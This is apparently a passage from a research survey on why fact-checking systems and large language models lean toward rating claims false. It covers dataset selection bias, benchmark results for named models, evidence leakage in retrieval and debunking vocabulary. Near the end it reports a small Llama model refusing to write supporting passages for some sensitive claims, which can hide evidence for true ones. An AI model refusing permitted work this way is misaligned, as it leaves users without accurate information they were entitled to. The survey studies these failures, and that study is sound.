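Suppose 5,000 claims are circulating, and some contain the word "secret". Fact-checkers are drawn to investigate these claims but rarely publish a verdict when one turns out to be true. They publish verdicts on 20 percent of false claims with the word, 5 percent of false claims without it, and 2 percent of true claims, with or without it.

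| | Contains "secret" | Does not contain it |
|---|---|---|
| False claims in circulation | 300 | 700 |
| True claims in circulation | 400 | 3,600 |
| Share of circulating claims that are false | 43% | 16% |
| Checked false claims | 60 | 35 |
| Checked true claims | 8 | 72 |
| Share of checked claims that are false | 88% | 33% |

Among all claims in circulation, the word "secret" appears in 30 percent of false claims and 10 percent of true ones, so seeing it should triple the odds that a claim is false. Among checked claims, it appears in 63 percent of false claims and 10 percent of true ones, so a classifier trained on them would learn to multiply the odds by 6.3. A factor of 3 reflects the word's real association with false claims, and the remaining factor of 2.1 comes from how claims were selected for checking, but the classifier cannot separate the two.

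The celebrity names in FakeNewsNet may be a mixture of this kind, since gossip about famous people may well be less reliable than other news. FEVER's "did not" is a much less useful clue outside the dataset, because there is no reason to think 83 percent of all negative statements are false.

Even a fair clue in a claim's wording cannot replace evidence, because the same words can be true one day and false the next. Schuster and colleagues give the example "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", which was true until the tennis player Simona Halep won Wimbledon in July 2019.

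## Whether large language models lean toward answering "false"

A large language model can judge a claim without any training on labelled fact-checks, so the giveaway words in one dataset won't necessarily affect it. It may still lean toward "false", making more errors on true claims than on false ones. Ordinary collections of fact-checks are bad at revealing this because most of their claims are false. In an archive where 92 percent of the claims are false, a model that labels every uncertain claim "false" will look accurate. A fair test needs roughly equal numbers of true and false claims, or at least a separate score for each.

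### How VERITAS balances true and false claims

The largest test of this kind uses VERITAS, the collection of fact-checked claims, images and videos that Rothermel and colleagues built. It contains 25,000 claims from 104 fact-checking organisations in 54 languages, with 1,000 from each quarter between January 2020 and March 2026. Half of each quarter's claims are true, and half are false or misleading.

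Fact-checkers confirm so few claims that nearly all the true ones in VERITAS are corrected claims, false claims that language models rewrote just enough to make them true. The models used the fact-checker's reasons and kept any picture or video. For instance, a false claim that a city had banned petrol cars might become a true claim that its council had debated a ban. Rothermel and colleagues then discarded 23.1 percent of the rewritten claims because an automated check flagged them as irrelevant, too specific or not worth sharing.

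Each claim has a score between −1 (false or misleading) and +1 (true and in context), where 0 means that there is not enough information. Four language models set this score after reading the fact-checker's article. Human readers who checked 204 claims agreed with the choice between "true", "false" and "not enough information" 97.5 percent of the time. The model being tested gives its own score without seeing the article, and its error on the claim is

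(model's score − correct score)².

Calling a true claim false produces an error of 4, because the two scores are 2 apart. Answering "not enough information" produces an error of 1, and a perfect answer produces 0. The published figures are averages over many claims.

### Eight models on claims from early 2026

Rothermel and colleagues tested eight models on the claims from the first quarter of 2026, all of which appeared after the models' training data ended. Each model answered once from memory and once with a search tool.

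| Model | From memory: true claims | From memory: false claims | With search: true claims | With search: false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.210 | 0.049 | 0.643 | 0.132 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.097 | 0.167 | 0.371 | 0.173 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.179 | 0.240 | 0.544 | 0.166 |
| GPT-4o | 1.418 | 0.247 | 1.362 | 0.333 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.572 | 0.337 | 0.161 | 0.202 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 1.404 | 0.373 | 0.393 | 0.240 |
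| Gemma 4 | 1.059 | 0.290 | 0.277 | 0.438 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.270 | 0.635 | 1.032 | 0.707 |

When answering from memory, all eight models made larger errors on true claims than on false ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most lopsided, with an error of 1.210 on true claims, about 25 times its error of 0.049 on false ones. A model that completely reversed 30 percent of the true claims and judged the rest perfectly would have an error of 1.210, while 0.049 corresponds to reversing about 1 percent of the false ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro had helped to write that quarter's corrected claims with access to the fact-checkers' reasons, but it still rejected many of them when answering from memory.

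A model can have a large error because it declined to decide, not only because it called true claims false. Rothermel and colleagues also report each model's average absolute error, which is the distance between the two scores without squaring. A model's squared error would be twice its absolute error if all its mistakes were complete reversals (4 compared with 2), and the two would be equal if all its mistakes came from answering "not enough information". They are almost equal for GPT-5.2, at 0.701 and 0.691 across all claims. Gemini 3.1 Pro's squared error is about one and a half times its absolute error (0.636 and 0.412).

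GPT-5.2 probably withheld a verdict on many true claims, while Gemini 3.1 Pro confidently rejected them. Both count as a lean toward "false", since GPT-5.2 gave a verdict much more often on false claims than on true ones. But when a claim is true, a user is better off reading "I can't confirm this" than "this is false".

### What changes when models can search

The search tool returned only pages published before the date of the claim, so a model could not look up the later fact-check. It could run up to five searches per claim and read the full text of some of the results.

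Searching lowered every model's error on true claims, in most cases by a lot. Claude Opus 4.6 ended up nearly even, with errors of 0.161 on true claims and 0.202 on false ones, and Gemma 4 now made larger errors on false claims than on true ones. The other six models still leaned toward "false", and GPT-4o, the oldest model tested, hardly improved. But five of the eight models did worse on false claims with search than without it, so search seems to have made these models more willing to answer "true" in general, as well as better informed.

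The software around a model can matter more than the model itself. Rothermel and colleagues also tested LOKI, an open-source fact-checking system that can run on different language models. With Claude Opus 4.6, LOKI's average error was 3.195 on true claims and 0.080 on false ones. The average for true claims could be that high only if LOKI put at least 73 percent of them on the "false" side of the scale. With the ordinary search tool, the same model was among the most balanced in the test. With Gemma 4, LOKI made larger errors on false claims than on true ones (1.336 and 0.892). A lean measured with one combination of model, instructions and tools may therefore not appear when the same model is used in another product.

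### Whether resemblance to a debunked claim explains the gap

Almost every true claim in VERITAS is a corrected version of a false one. A model might reject such a claim because it resembles something that fact-checkers have debunked, which is form (c) of the "contested means false" rule. Rothermel and colleagues compared corrected claims with the 147 claims in their data that fact-checkers had themselves found to be true. They designed this test to find out whether corrected claims can be recognized by their style, but it is also relevant here.

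| Type of claim | GPT-5.2: error | GPT-5.2: accuracy | Gemini 3 Pro: error | Gemini 3 Pro: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by fact-checkers (147) | 0.577 | 71.4% | 0.264 | 88.4% |
| Corrected (300) | 0.460 | 66.3% | 0.270 | 83.7% |
| False or misleading (300) | 0.189 | 82.0% | 0.349 | 74.7% |

If resemblance were the main cause, both models should have done clearly worse on the corrected claims than on the confirmed ones. But GPT-5.2's error was smaller on the corrected claims, and Gemini 3 Pro's was about the same on both. Both models were about five percentage points less accurate on the corrected claims, though in samples this small that difference could easily be chance. GPT-5.2's error on confirmed claims was three times its error on false ones, so its lean toward "false" does not depend on the rewriting.

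The dates also make resemblance a less likely explanation for the results from early 2026. Fact-checkers debunked the original versions of those claims after the models' training data ended, so a model answering from memory could not have recognised those particular claims. It could still have recognised older rumours of the same type, since many rumours recur.

This test cannot rule out that both groups of true claims broadly resemble misinformation, because a claim that a fact-checker confirmed had usually looked doubtful to somebody. True statements that nobody had questioned would make a better comparison.

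Gemini 3 Pro did not lean toward "false" in this smaller test. It was less accurate on false claims than on either kind of true claim. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, leaned heavily toward "false" on the claims from early 2026. The difference could come from the model version or the dates of the claims. It could also come from the set-up, since Rothermel and colleagues do not state whether the models could search in the smaller test.

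### A Llama model that called most climate claims false

Usmanova and colleagues report a more extreme result for an older model, Meta's Llama 3.1-70B. It answered "refutes" for more than 85 percent of the claims in ClimateFEVER, although that label is correct for fewer than 20 percent of them.

They do not state whether Llama had any evidence when it answered "refutes" 85 percent of the time, but its accuracy shows that it saw only the claim. Fewer than 20 percent of the claims are refuted, so those answers could be right for at most 20 percent of all claims. Its other answers could add at most 15 percent, for a maximum accuracy of 35 percent. Llama was right on 44.2 percent of the claims with retrieved evidence, which is above that maximum, and on 24 percent without it.

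Llama's results on ClimateCheck, a dataset of climate claims, do not fit Usmanova and colleagues' suggestion that the model tends to treat any climate-related claim as false. Only 12 percent of the labels in ClimateCheck are "refutes", yet Llama scored an F1 of 50.4 on refuted claims when given only the claim. It could not have scored that well if it had answered "refutes" for more than about 36 percent of the claims.

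The instructions differed between the two datasets, though. On ClimateCheck, the model chose between three answers and had to reason step by step. On ClimateFEVER, it had a fourth option, for conflicting evidence, and Usmanova and colleagues dropped the step-by-step reasoning because it had not consistently helped. The claims also differ, so it is unclear whether the instructions caused the collapse. But both datasets cover climate, and the lean was strong in one and absent in the other, so it is unlikely to be a fixed tendency in how the model judges climate claims.

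### Models that lean toward "true"

Early language models often made the opposite mistake and rated false claims as true. In *A Revisit of Fake News Dataset with Augmented Fact-checking by ChatGPT*, Li, Zhang and Zhang (2023) asked text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, to score the truthfulness of 22,337 statements from PolitiFact on a scale of 0 to 100. If scores of 50 or more count as true, the model rated 67 percent of the statements true, while PolitiFact's journalists had rated only 31 percent "True", "Mostly True" or "Half True". Of the 11,887 statements that the model scored 80 or higher, the journalists had rated 42 percent mostly or completely false.

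Some of this disagreement probably arose because the model was too lenient, although Li and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the journalists were too strict or politically biased. The model answered from memory in about 65 words, while the journalists investigated each statement and wrote about 950. The model still rated 71 percent of the Facebook claims false, compared with 95 percent for the journalists.

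Another early test supports the same conclusion. In a 2023 study described in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025), Hoes and colleagues gave ChatGPT 12,784 fact-checked statements. ChatGPT judged 72 percent correctly and did better on the true statements than on the false ones.

Other research looks for "truth bias", the tendency to believe that people are being honest whether or not they are. Psychologists have documented it in humans many times. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Markowitz and Hancock (2024), who found truth-bias rates of 67 to 99 percent across early language models, often higher than those of people. It also cites later research in which reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, averaged 59.3 percent.

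Instructions affect truth bias too. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) describes tests of four models on written statements, some of them deceptive. With a simple prompt, the models tended to accept the statements as honest. More detailed prompts changed the pattern in the smaller models, but in the larger models the truth bias came back with every type of prompt.

These findings do not contradict the VERITAS results, because an honest statement can still be false, as when someone sincerely repeats a false rumour. A model may reasonably rate a stranger's description of a holiday as honest and a viral post about a war as doubtful. The findings do show that language models have no general tendency toward disbelief. If a model leans toward "false" on fact-checkers' claims, the cause is probably something about those claims or the task.

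Grok is the best example of a system in everyday use with no strong lean. When it gave a clear verdict on a post that X users had questioned, it judged the post true 51.4 percent of the time. Wack and Warren also asked Perplexity's system about a sample of posts on which Grok had given a mixed verdict, and it judged 100 of the 167 it could settle to be accurate. Grok may therefore have a small lean toward "false", because it may have hedged somewhat more often on true posts than on false ones, as GPT-5.2 seems to have done on VERITAS.

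### How the request changes the answer

Asking a model to check a statement may also make it more doubtful. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested this on seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.5. The researchers turned exam questions into 2,685 false statements and 895 true ones, spread evenly across five languages. In one prompt, they asked the models directly whether a statement was true. In another, a student preparing for an exam asked for search terms or study resources related to the statement, and in a third, a professor asked for academic papers about it.

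The models objected to false statements more often when the user asked whether the statements were true than when a student or professor wanted help finding material. In the second situation, they objected in 65.3 percent of responses. The difference varied between models, and two Qwen models objected almost as often in both situations. Models also objected less to a statement if the user said it came from a textbook than if the user said it came from a friend.

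This is some support for form (a) of the "contested means false" rule, in which the request itself is the cue. But the statements were false, so the extra objections were correct. Evidence of a lean toward "false" would also require models to reject more *true* statements when asked to verify them.

One remedy the researchers tried hints that this can happen. They made each response begin with "Wait a minute", which led the models to object to false statements more often, but some of these increases came with more wrong objections to true statements. A request to verify could also have a larger effect on claims the model knows little about than on exam questions, which have settled answers that it may well know.

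### Which explanation fits the evidence

Missing knowledge explains much of the VERITAS results. Search lowered every model's error on true claims, and models answering from memory did better on older claims. Rothermel and colleagues tested the effect of a claim's age with 2,500 claims spread evenly over all the quarters. Every model's error was higher on claims from after its training data ended, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from around 0.3 to over 0.7.

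They do not report separate errors on true and false claims for this test, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall error from memory, 0.309, limits how far it could have leaned toward "false". Half the claims are true, so its error on those could have been at most 0.618, even if it had judged every false claim perfectly. That maximum is about half its error on the true claims from early 2026.

Missing knowledge cannot be the whole explanation, however. A model that has never heard of an event should answer "not enough information", which is equally wrong for true and false claims. Something else must make models answer "false" when they don't know, or at least make them more prone to reject a claim than to confirm it.

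Comparing VERITAS with the tests by Saju and colleagues suggests that models also lean toward answering "false" on other collections of claims. Saju and colleagues asked five older models to fact-check 61,514 claims in 30 languages. Surprisingly, GPT-4o was more accurate on claims that appeared after its training data ended (80.5 percent) than on earlier ones (72.6 percent). GPT-3.5 improved from 66.1 to 79.8 percent. On VERITAS, GPT-4o was less accurate on the later claims.

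The mix of claims could explain the contradiction. VERITAS contains equal numbers of true and false claims throughout, while Saju and colleagues used fact-checkers' claims in roughly their natural proportions, and fact-checkers have confirmed fewer claims in recent years. A model that answers "false" whenever it lacks information would be right more often as true claims became rarer. Saju and colleagues suggest other explanations, such as updates to the models after their official cutoff dates or the models' reliance on the style of claims. The explanation based on the mix of claims remains a conjecture, because Saju and colleagues do not give accuracy by verdict in their comparison and GPT-4o declined to judge 43 percent of the claims.

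One possible reason models answer "false" when they don't know is that they have learned to expect claims submitted for checking to be false. Results from GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, fit this idea. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) used it to score how misleading 2,159 PolitiFact claims were. False and mostly false claims averaged 0.914, and true and mostly true claims averaged 0.727, so the model could tell the two groups apart to some extent but gave even the true claims high scores. Depending on the threshold, it recognised 91 or 92 percent of the false claims but only 52 or 66 percent of the true ones. A model that had learned from fact-checks would show the same pattern of scores, because the selection of claims for checking raises the apparent chance of falsehood for every claim without changing their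 order.

This evidence is still indirect. A true claim can be misleading, so some of the high scores may be fair. PolitiFact's journalists also thought the claims they confirmed were worth investigating, and such claims may be harder to judge than most true statements.

The strict definition of truth in VERITAS could also push a model toward "false", even if the model has not learned to expect false claims. A claim must be accurate and complete, and any picture or video must be in its proper context. Failing any one of these requirements makes the whole claim false or misleading. If a model is 80 percent confident that a claim meets each requirement and treats the three as independent, it will give the claim only a 51 percent chance of meeting them all (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). At 75 percent confidence in each, the chance falls to 42 percent, and the model should reject the claim. Search would reduce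 this effect by making the model more certain about each requirement.

Training that discourages harmful output may also make models lean toward "false". In *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025), researchers asked a small Llama model to write passages for and against various claims. It refused to support some potentially harmful claims, including ones about COVID-19 and Donald Trump, but readily criticized them. Such a model might be less likely to confirm a sensitive claim that is true. But when the researchers steered a fact-checking system toward supportive material, the overall distribution of its verdicts shifted by only 4 percent.

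Missing knowledge about recent events is therefore the best-supported trigger for the lean toward "false" in VERITAS, but it is unclear why models reject claims when they lack this knowledge. Either a learned expectation that claims are usually false, or caution about sensitive topics combined with a demanding definition of truth, would explain the pattern across several datasets. No experiment has varied both the age of the claims and the wording of the request while scoring true and false claims separately.

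Rejecting unfamiliar claims works well when the claims come from fact-checkers. Only about 0.3 percent of the fact-checks behind VERITAS had fully confirmed a claim, so answering "false" to every unfamiliar one would almost always have been right. The strategy fails when people use the same model to check ordinary news.

### What a wrong "false" does to readers

The harm depends on how many of the claims people submit are true. Suppose a system rejects 99 percent of false claims but also 30 percent of true ones. That was roughly Gemini 3.1 Pro's record when answering from memory in early 2026, if all its errors were complete reversals.

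| Share of submitted claims that are false | Share of the system's "false" verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 92% | 3% |
| 50% | 23% |
| 20% | 55% |

In a typical archive of fact-checks, readers could rely on the system's "false" verdicts. If only a fifth of the claims were false, more than half of those verdicts would be wrong. The actual share of wrong "false" verdicts would probably be lower for ordinary news that the model already knew about or could look up.

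Readers may not know to discount "false" verdicts from a system that leans toward them. In September 2026, Wack and Warren asked 1,000 American adults how often they thought Grok answered "true" when people asked it to check a claim. The median answer was in the 45 to 54 percent range, close to the share of Grok's clear verdicts that were "true". Someone who expected the same balance from a system that leaned toward "false" would take its rejections too seriously.

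Inaccurate or poorly justified fact-checks can impair people's ability to judge headlines, according to a 2024 experiment led by DeVerna. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) cites that experiment and shows how often language models can give wrong verdicts. The researchers asked models from 2024 and early 2025 to choose among PolitiFact's six ratings, and the standard models, working from memory, reached a macro F1 of only about 10 to 30. Six ratings are harder to predict than two, and many of the mistakes may have been between neighbouring ratings.

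People do not automatically accept a model's correction. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, 300 people rated the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a model's response. English speakers rated the statements inaccurate only 46.7 percent of the time after reading explicit refutations, and 28.7 percent of the time after reading indirect objections. Many participants may have missed the objection, which typically took up two or three lines in a response of about 47. Readers are less likely to miss a one-word "false" in answer to a direct question.

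Many readers are already too doubtful of accurate news. Wack and Warren cite a meta-analysis of 67 experimental articles by Pfänder and Altay (2025), which found that people were worse at recognising true news than false news. In survey experiments by Hoes and colleagues (2024), fact-checks, media literacy lessons and news coverage of misinformation all reduced belief in false information, but they also made factual information seem less credible. Wack and other colleagues found in 2026 that confirming accurate information can strengthen people's belief in what is true.

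## How retrieved evidence can give the verdict away

Giving a model evidence should make it rely less on a claim's wording, but the choice of claims to fact-check also affects what evidence a search finds. Once fact-checkers have published a verdict on a claim, a search often returns their article or a page that repeats it. Nobody writes such an article about an ordinary true claim, such as that a town library closes at six on Fridays, and a search may return nothing that addresses it.

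When a claim has already been fact-checked, the search results can give a retrieve-then-verify system three cues to the verdict. The system can copy a published verdict that appears in the results, react to debunking words such as "hoax", or treat the existence of a dispute as evidence against the claim. A new claim has no fact-check yet, so a test full of published verdicts cannot show how a system would handle it.

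### Leaked fact-checks in MultiFC

MultiFC includes Google results for each of its fact-checked claims. In *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) looked for results that came from a fact-checking site or contained phrases typical of a verdict. They found at least one such result for 69.7 percent of the 16,244 false or misleading claims. Excluding fact-checkers' own sites would not have removed every such result. One was a Pinterest page about the story that the singer Merle Haggard had left his estate to an LGBT group, which the page attributed to "fake news".

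The true figure is probably higher. When Glockner and colleagues read the results themselves, they found leaked evidence for 97 of 100 flagged claims and 32 of 100 unflagged claims. These rates imply that about 77 percent of the false or misleading claims had leaked evidence.

They then trained BERT to predict ratings from the search results. On PolitiFact claims with a detected leak, its accuracy was 59.3 percent when it was also given the claim and 59.2 percent when it wasn't, so including the claim made almost no difference. On PolitiFact claims with no detected leak, its accuracy was 25.9 percent with the claim and 23 percent without it. The gap between claims with and without detected leaks was smaller on Snopes (68.7 against 57.2 percent when BERT was given the claim). Snopes claims with leaks were also more often false, but leaks still made a difference when the researchers tested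 the same claims using search results with and without leaks.

### Why counter-evidence is often missing

Removing the leaks leaves many false claims with nothing to refute them. One example is the rumour that "Half a million sharks could be killed to make the COVID-19 vaccine". Before fact-checkers investigated, nobody had any reason to write that the vaccines would not kill sharks. The fact-checkers refuted the claim by showing that it rested on the false assumption that the vaccines used squalene, an oil harvested from sharks.

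Glockner and colleagues studied how PolitiFact and Snopes refuted 75 false claims. The fact-checkers found evidence that directly contradicted the claim in only 20 cases. In 49, they had to trace the claim to its origin and show, for example, that someone had misread a law or believed a satirical article. In five, they rejected the claim because no trustworthy evidence supported it. A system that has only the claim's text and some search results will struggle to trace a claim this way.

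Rejecting a claim for lack of support is reasonable if the event would have made the news, as the killing of half a million sharks surely would. Lack of support is a poor reason to reject a claim about library opening hours, which the news rarely reports.

### What later benchmarks do about dates and leaks

In *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition*, V, Prabhu and Anand (2025) tried to keep both published fact-checks and later evidence out of their dataset, QuanTemp++, which has about 15,000 claims involving numbers or dates. They excluded more than 150 fact-checking sites from the search results and used the "before:" filter to limit searches to pages published before a given date. Some hindsight remains because a language model wrote the search queries from the fact-checkers' articles. The evidence they collected added little. RoBERTa was right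 63.2 percent of the time from the claim alone, 65.3 percent with this evidence and 69.7 percent with the fact-checkers' own explanations.

The "before:" filter is also unreliable. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) audits it on Google using 393 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. For 71 percent of the questions, at least one page contained important information from after the cutoff date, and for 41 percent, at least one page gave the answer directly. Some pages had changed since publication, some linked to related content, and some had unreliable dates. Leaks may be less common for claims about past events than for forecasting questions, whose answers always come after the cutoff. Even so, the finding is a reason for caution about any test that filters by date, including the VERITAS tests in which search reduced errors on true claims.

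In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) estimated how much later evidence helps. They removed fact-checking sites from AVeriTeC's evidence, worked out publication dates where they could, and tested the language model Qwen3-14B on 2,513 claims.

| Claims | Accuracy with evidence dated before the claim | Accuracy with all evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence dated before the claim (54%) | 74.6% | 83.5% |
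| Some evidence dated before the claim (46%) | 82.4% | 85.5% |
| All claims | 78.2% | 84.4% |

The gain of about three points in the second row is an upper limit on the benefit of hindsight, because the full set also includes undated pages that may be older than the claim. In the first row, the model started with no evidence, so most of the gain may come from having any evidence at all. Across all claims, the full evidence raised the share of supported claims that the model recognised by 10.4 points, more than it raised overall accuracy, so missing evidence lowered the model's accuracy more on true claims than on others.

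On QuanTemp++, only 4.1 percent of the evidence appeared to be newer than the claim, and this newer evidence made no measurable difference. But Lu and Setiawan took most of the evidence dates from web addresses and search snippets, which would not show later updates to a page.

### The vocabulary of debunking

Words associated with debunking can mislead a system even when they have nothing to do with the claim. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave models passages written for other claims. For the claim "Being vegan for a year saves 365 animals", one passage traced an unrelated story to "A prank website called React 365". Copies of a small Qwen model proposed quotations for or against the claim, and another copy audited them. The proposers offered the line about the prank website as a refutation, the auditor accepted it,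 and the system answered "refuted". When the same model judged the claim in a single step, it abstained.

Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, provides broader evidence from a masked diffusion model called LLaDA-8B. Most language models write from left to right. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and can fill them in any order, so a researcher can fix some words and let the model supply the rest. Devasier used AVeriTeC claims with their evidence, and the model had to answer "True" (supported) or "False" (refuted). The test had three steps:

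1. Devasier fixed the *wrong* verdict and let the model write a justification to go with it.
2. Devasier hid words in the justification that state a verdict, such as "true", "false", "supported" and "refuted".
3. Devasier fixed this justification and let the model fill in only the verdict.

Accuracy fell to 57.3 percent, compared with 86.2 percent when the model wrote its own verdict and justification normally. The drop was much larger for supported claims.

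| Correct verdict | Verdict the justification was meant to defend | Accuracy | Share answered "False" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | Refuted | 17.2% | 82.8% |
| Refuted | Supported | 73.4% | 73.4% |

The model answered "False" most of the time, whichever verdict the justification was meant to defend. Devasier also reports that the model followed refuting justifications 85.6 percent of the time and supporting ones 26.6 percent, but these are largely the same results expressed differently. The 26.6 percent is 100 minus 73.4, and the 85.6 percent is close to the 82.8 percent in the table, though Devasier does not explain the small difference.

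### A prior against checked claims, or plainer language?

Devasier suggests two reasons for the imbalance. First, refuting language is more explicit. Words such as "hoax", "satire" and "fake news" remain after the verdict words are removed, while supporting text loses most of its signal about the verdict. Second, when support looks weak, the model relies on a prior that claims under scrutiny tend to be false. Such a prior would be form (a) of the "contested means false" rule.

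The experiment gives good support to the first explanation. The list of hidden words contains "incorrectly" but not "incorrect", and one of the refuting justifications that Devasier reproduces calls a date "incorrect". The model could also recognise clear support. With AVeriTeC's human-written justifications, it was right 97.1 percent of the time. The accuracy figures imply that about 29 percent of the claims were supported, so even if all the model's errors were on those claims, it got at least 90 percent of them right. A good justification could therefore overcome any prior the model had. This evidence would be weaker if the human-written justifications kept their verdict words, and Devasier does not say whether they did.

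In 44 percent of cases, the model wrote a justification for the right verdict instead of the wrong one it was meant to defend. Some of the "supporting" texts therefore argued against the claim, and a model that answered "False" was following them correctly. If 44 percent of the supporting texts were like this, the model could have followed as many as 48 percent of the genuine ones (26.6 divided by 56), which is still far below the share of refuting texts it followed.

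An experiment with no refuting language provides evidence for a prior toward "False". Lu and Setiawan asked models to judge AVeriTeC claims from memory, then replaced the names, places and dates in the claims with placeholders. With placeholders, Qwen3-14B's accuracy on supported claims fell from 42.1 to 13.1 percent, while its accuracy on refuted claims rose from 84.6 to 93.7 percent. Another recent model, phi-4, showed the same pattern. The much older GPT-2-XL moved toward "True", so placeholders do not push every model toward "False".

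As on VERITAS, missing knowledge explains the errors but not why the models answered "False". A prior would explain that, but it need not be a prior about *checked* claims, because the models had to answer "True" or "False" even when a claim no longer made sense. In one case, the software labelled COVID-19 as a person's name, which left a claim that an unnamed country had developed a vaccine to fight an unnamed person.

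The lean toward "refuted" is much less visible when models can decline to answer. Pavlíček and colleagues tested two Qwen models on 300 claims, half supported and half refuted, without giving them the relevant evidence. The smaller model gave a verdict on only 43 claims, calling 32 refuted and 11 supported. The larger model called 14 refuted and seven supported. Most of these verdicts were correct, so the models may simply have remembered more about the false claims.

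Plainer language is therefore the better-supported explanation for the masked diffusion result. A prior toward one answer may also contribute, particularly when a model has little information and must choose between "True" and "False". Separating the two effects would require giving LLaDA equally plain supporting and refuting justifications, and also recording its answers with no justification.

### When a dispute counts as a refutation

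There is less evidence on whether systems treat a dispute itself as a refutation, which is form (d) of the rule. The closest result comes from the BERT models that Glockner and colleagues trained on Snopes claims. These models seemed to have learned to predict "false", the most common rating, from signs of a leaked fact-check, regardless of its verdict. As a result, they misjudged claims with other ratings.

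A more recent model sometimes made the opposite mistake. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) reports four refuted claims whose evidence pointed to a satirical or fabricated news source. The model answered "not enough information" because the passages did not address the event itself. Human fact-checkers often refute a claim on the grounds that it came from such a source. These cases show that a model does not always answer "refuted" when the source is dubious, but four are too few to show how common this caution is.

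### Refusals when a model writes its own search text

Some fact-checking systems use a language model to shape the search, which can bias the evidence before anyone judges it. HerO has a model write imaginary fact-checking passages about the claim, then looks for real documents that resemble them. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* used HerO and measured how often a small Llama model refused, finding that it would not support some sensitive claims.

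The model wrote eight passages for each of 500 AVeriTeC claims under each set of instructions. It refused at least once for 94 claims when asked for supporting passages, and for two when asked for refuting ones. But it refused to write only 5.3 percent of the supporting passages, so most claims still had some. One of the claims it would not support was that 5G causes COVID-19. A refusal to support a claim does little harm to the verdict if the claim is false but could hide useful evidence if it is true, and *(Fact) Check Your Bias* does not report how many of the 94 claims were true.

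The instructions had a large effect on what the system retrieved. Of all the documents found with either supporting or refuting passages, only 42 percent appeared in both sets. Documents found with neutral passages overlapped more with the refuting set, at 56 percent, which suggests that even the neutral search tilted slightly toward criticism.

The overall distribution of verdicts shifted only slightly, perhaps because the different documents contained much the same information. Changes to verdicts on individual claims could also have cancelled out.

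### Separating retrieval errors from judgement errors

A wrong verdict does not show whether a system failed to find the evidence or failed to use it. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček and colleagues followed known evidence through each stage of fact-checking, using a small Qwen model as the judge. They tested 293 claims, 100 from AVeriTeC and the rest from FEVER and a harder successor. They first searched small collections containing only the annotators' evidence, then full collections of Wikipedia passages or archived web pages.

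| What happened on claims with known evidence | Errors, small collections | Errors, full collections |
|---|---|---|
| The collection lacked some of the evidence | 0 | 37 |
| The search missed some of the evidence | 0 | 28 |
| The system found the evidence but did not pass all of it to the judge | 2 | 3 |
| A technical failure occurred | 4 | 2 |
| The judge had all the evidence, but the final verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
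| Total | 62 | 90 |

With the small collections, nearly all the errors came after retrieval. In 33 cases, the system answered "not enough information" although the judge had complete evidence for a "supported" or "refuted" verdict. The judge declined to decide in 15 of these. In the other 18, it gave a verdict but the program's validation rules overturned it. One rule, meant to check claims about what someone had said, treated the noun "states" in "35% of revenue goes to states" as a verb of speaking. On AVeriTeC, the rules reduced correct verdicts from 71 to 65, one fewer than always answering "refuted" would have achieved.

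With the full collections, accuracy on AVeriTeC fell to 36 percent. The system got 20 of the 66 refuted claims right, down from 42, and 14 of the 21 supported ones, down from 17. The larger drop on refuted claims fits Glockner and colleagues' argument about missing counter-evidence. The small collections contained annotators' answers, which could state a fact-checker's conclusion, while the full ones contained ordinary web pages. But the full collections were also much larger and often lacked a page that the annotators had cited, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing those answers. The AVeriTeC counts in the table's last column show only whether the system reached the cited pages, not whether it found the relevant passages.

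More searching did not clearly help. An agent that chose its own searches reached 42 percent on AVeriTeC, but with only 100 claims the six-point gain could be chance. Finding pages on the right subject could also lower accuracy. For 65 Wikipedia claims, the correct answer was "not enough information". The system got 49 of these right when it searched the small collections, which often held nothing on the subject, but only 14 when it searched all of Wikipedia. Almost all the new errors were verdicts of "supported" or "refuted", though the researchers did not check whether any of those verdicts were justified.

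The choice of judge can also make accuracy differ between supported and refuted claims, even when the evidence is identical. In their comparison of larger models, Pavlíček and colleagues gave each judge the annotators' evidence for 105 supported and 105 refuted claims, mixed with irrelevant passages. The small Qwen model got 72 of the supported claims and 74 of the refuted ones right. A Qwen model three times the size got 44 of the supported claims and 73 of the refuted ones right.

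The larger model had mostly withheld a verdict, answering "not enough information" on 59 of the supported claims. One of these claims named two men and said they had received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentences but did not name the men. The smaller model accepted the claim, while the larger one declined because it could not confirm the names. The instructions asked for evidence of the whole claim. This makes true claims harder to confirm, as does the strict definition of truth in VERITAS.

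## How a language model could pick up the rule during training

Researchers train classifiers on labelled fact-checks, but developers rarely train large language models that way. A language model that judges claims false because people dispute them must have picked up the rule while learning something else. That could happen in pretraining, when the model learns to predict text, or in post-training, when developers turn it into an assistant. They usually do this by training it to imitate example conversations (supervised fine-tuning) and then adjusting it toward the answers that people or other models prefer.

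### What usually follows a quoted claim

Most true statements appear in text without comment. A writer who quotes a claim and asks whether it is true often does so because the claim looks wrong. Fact-checkers confirm few of the claims they check, so a model predicting the text that follows the headline "Fact check: Did the mayor ban petrol cars?" will usually do best by predicting some version of "no".

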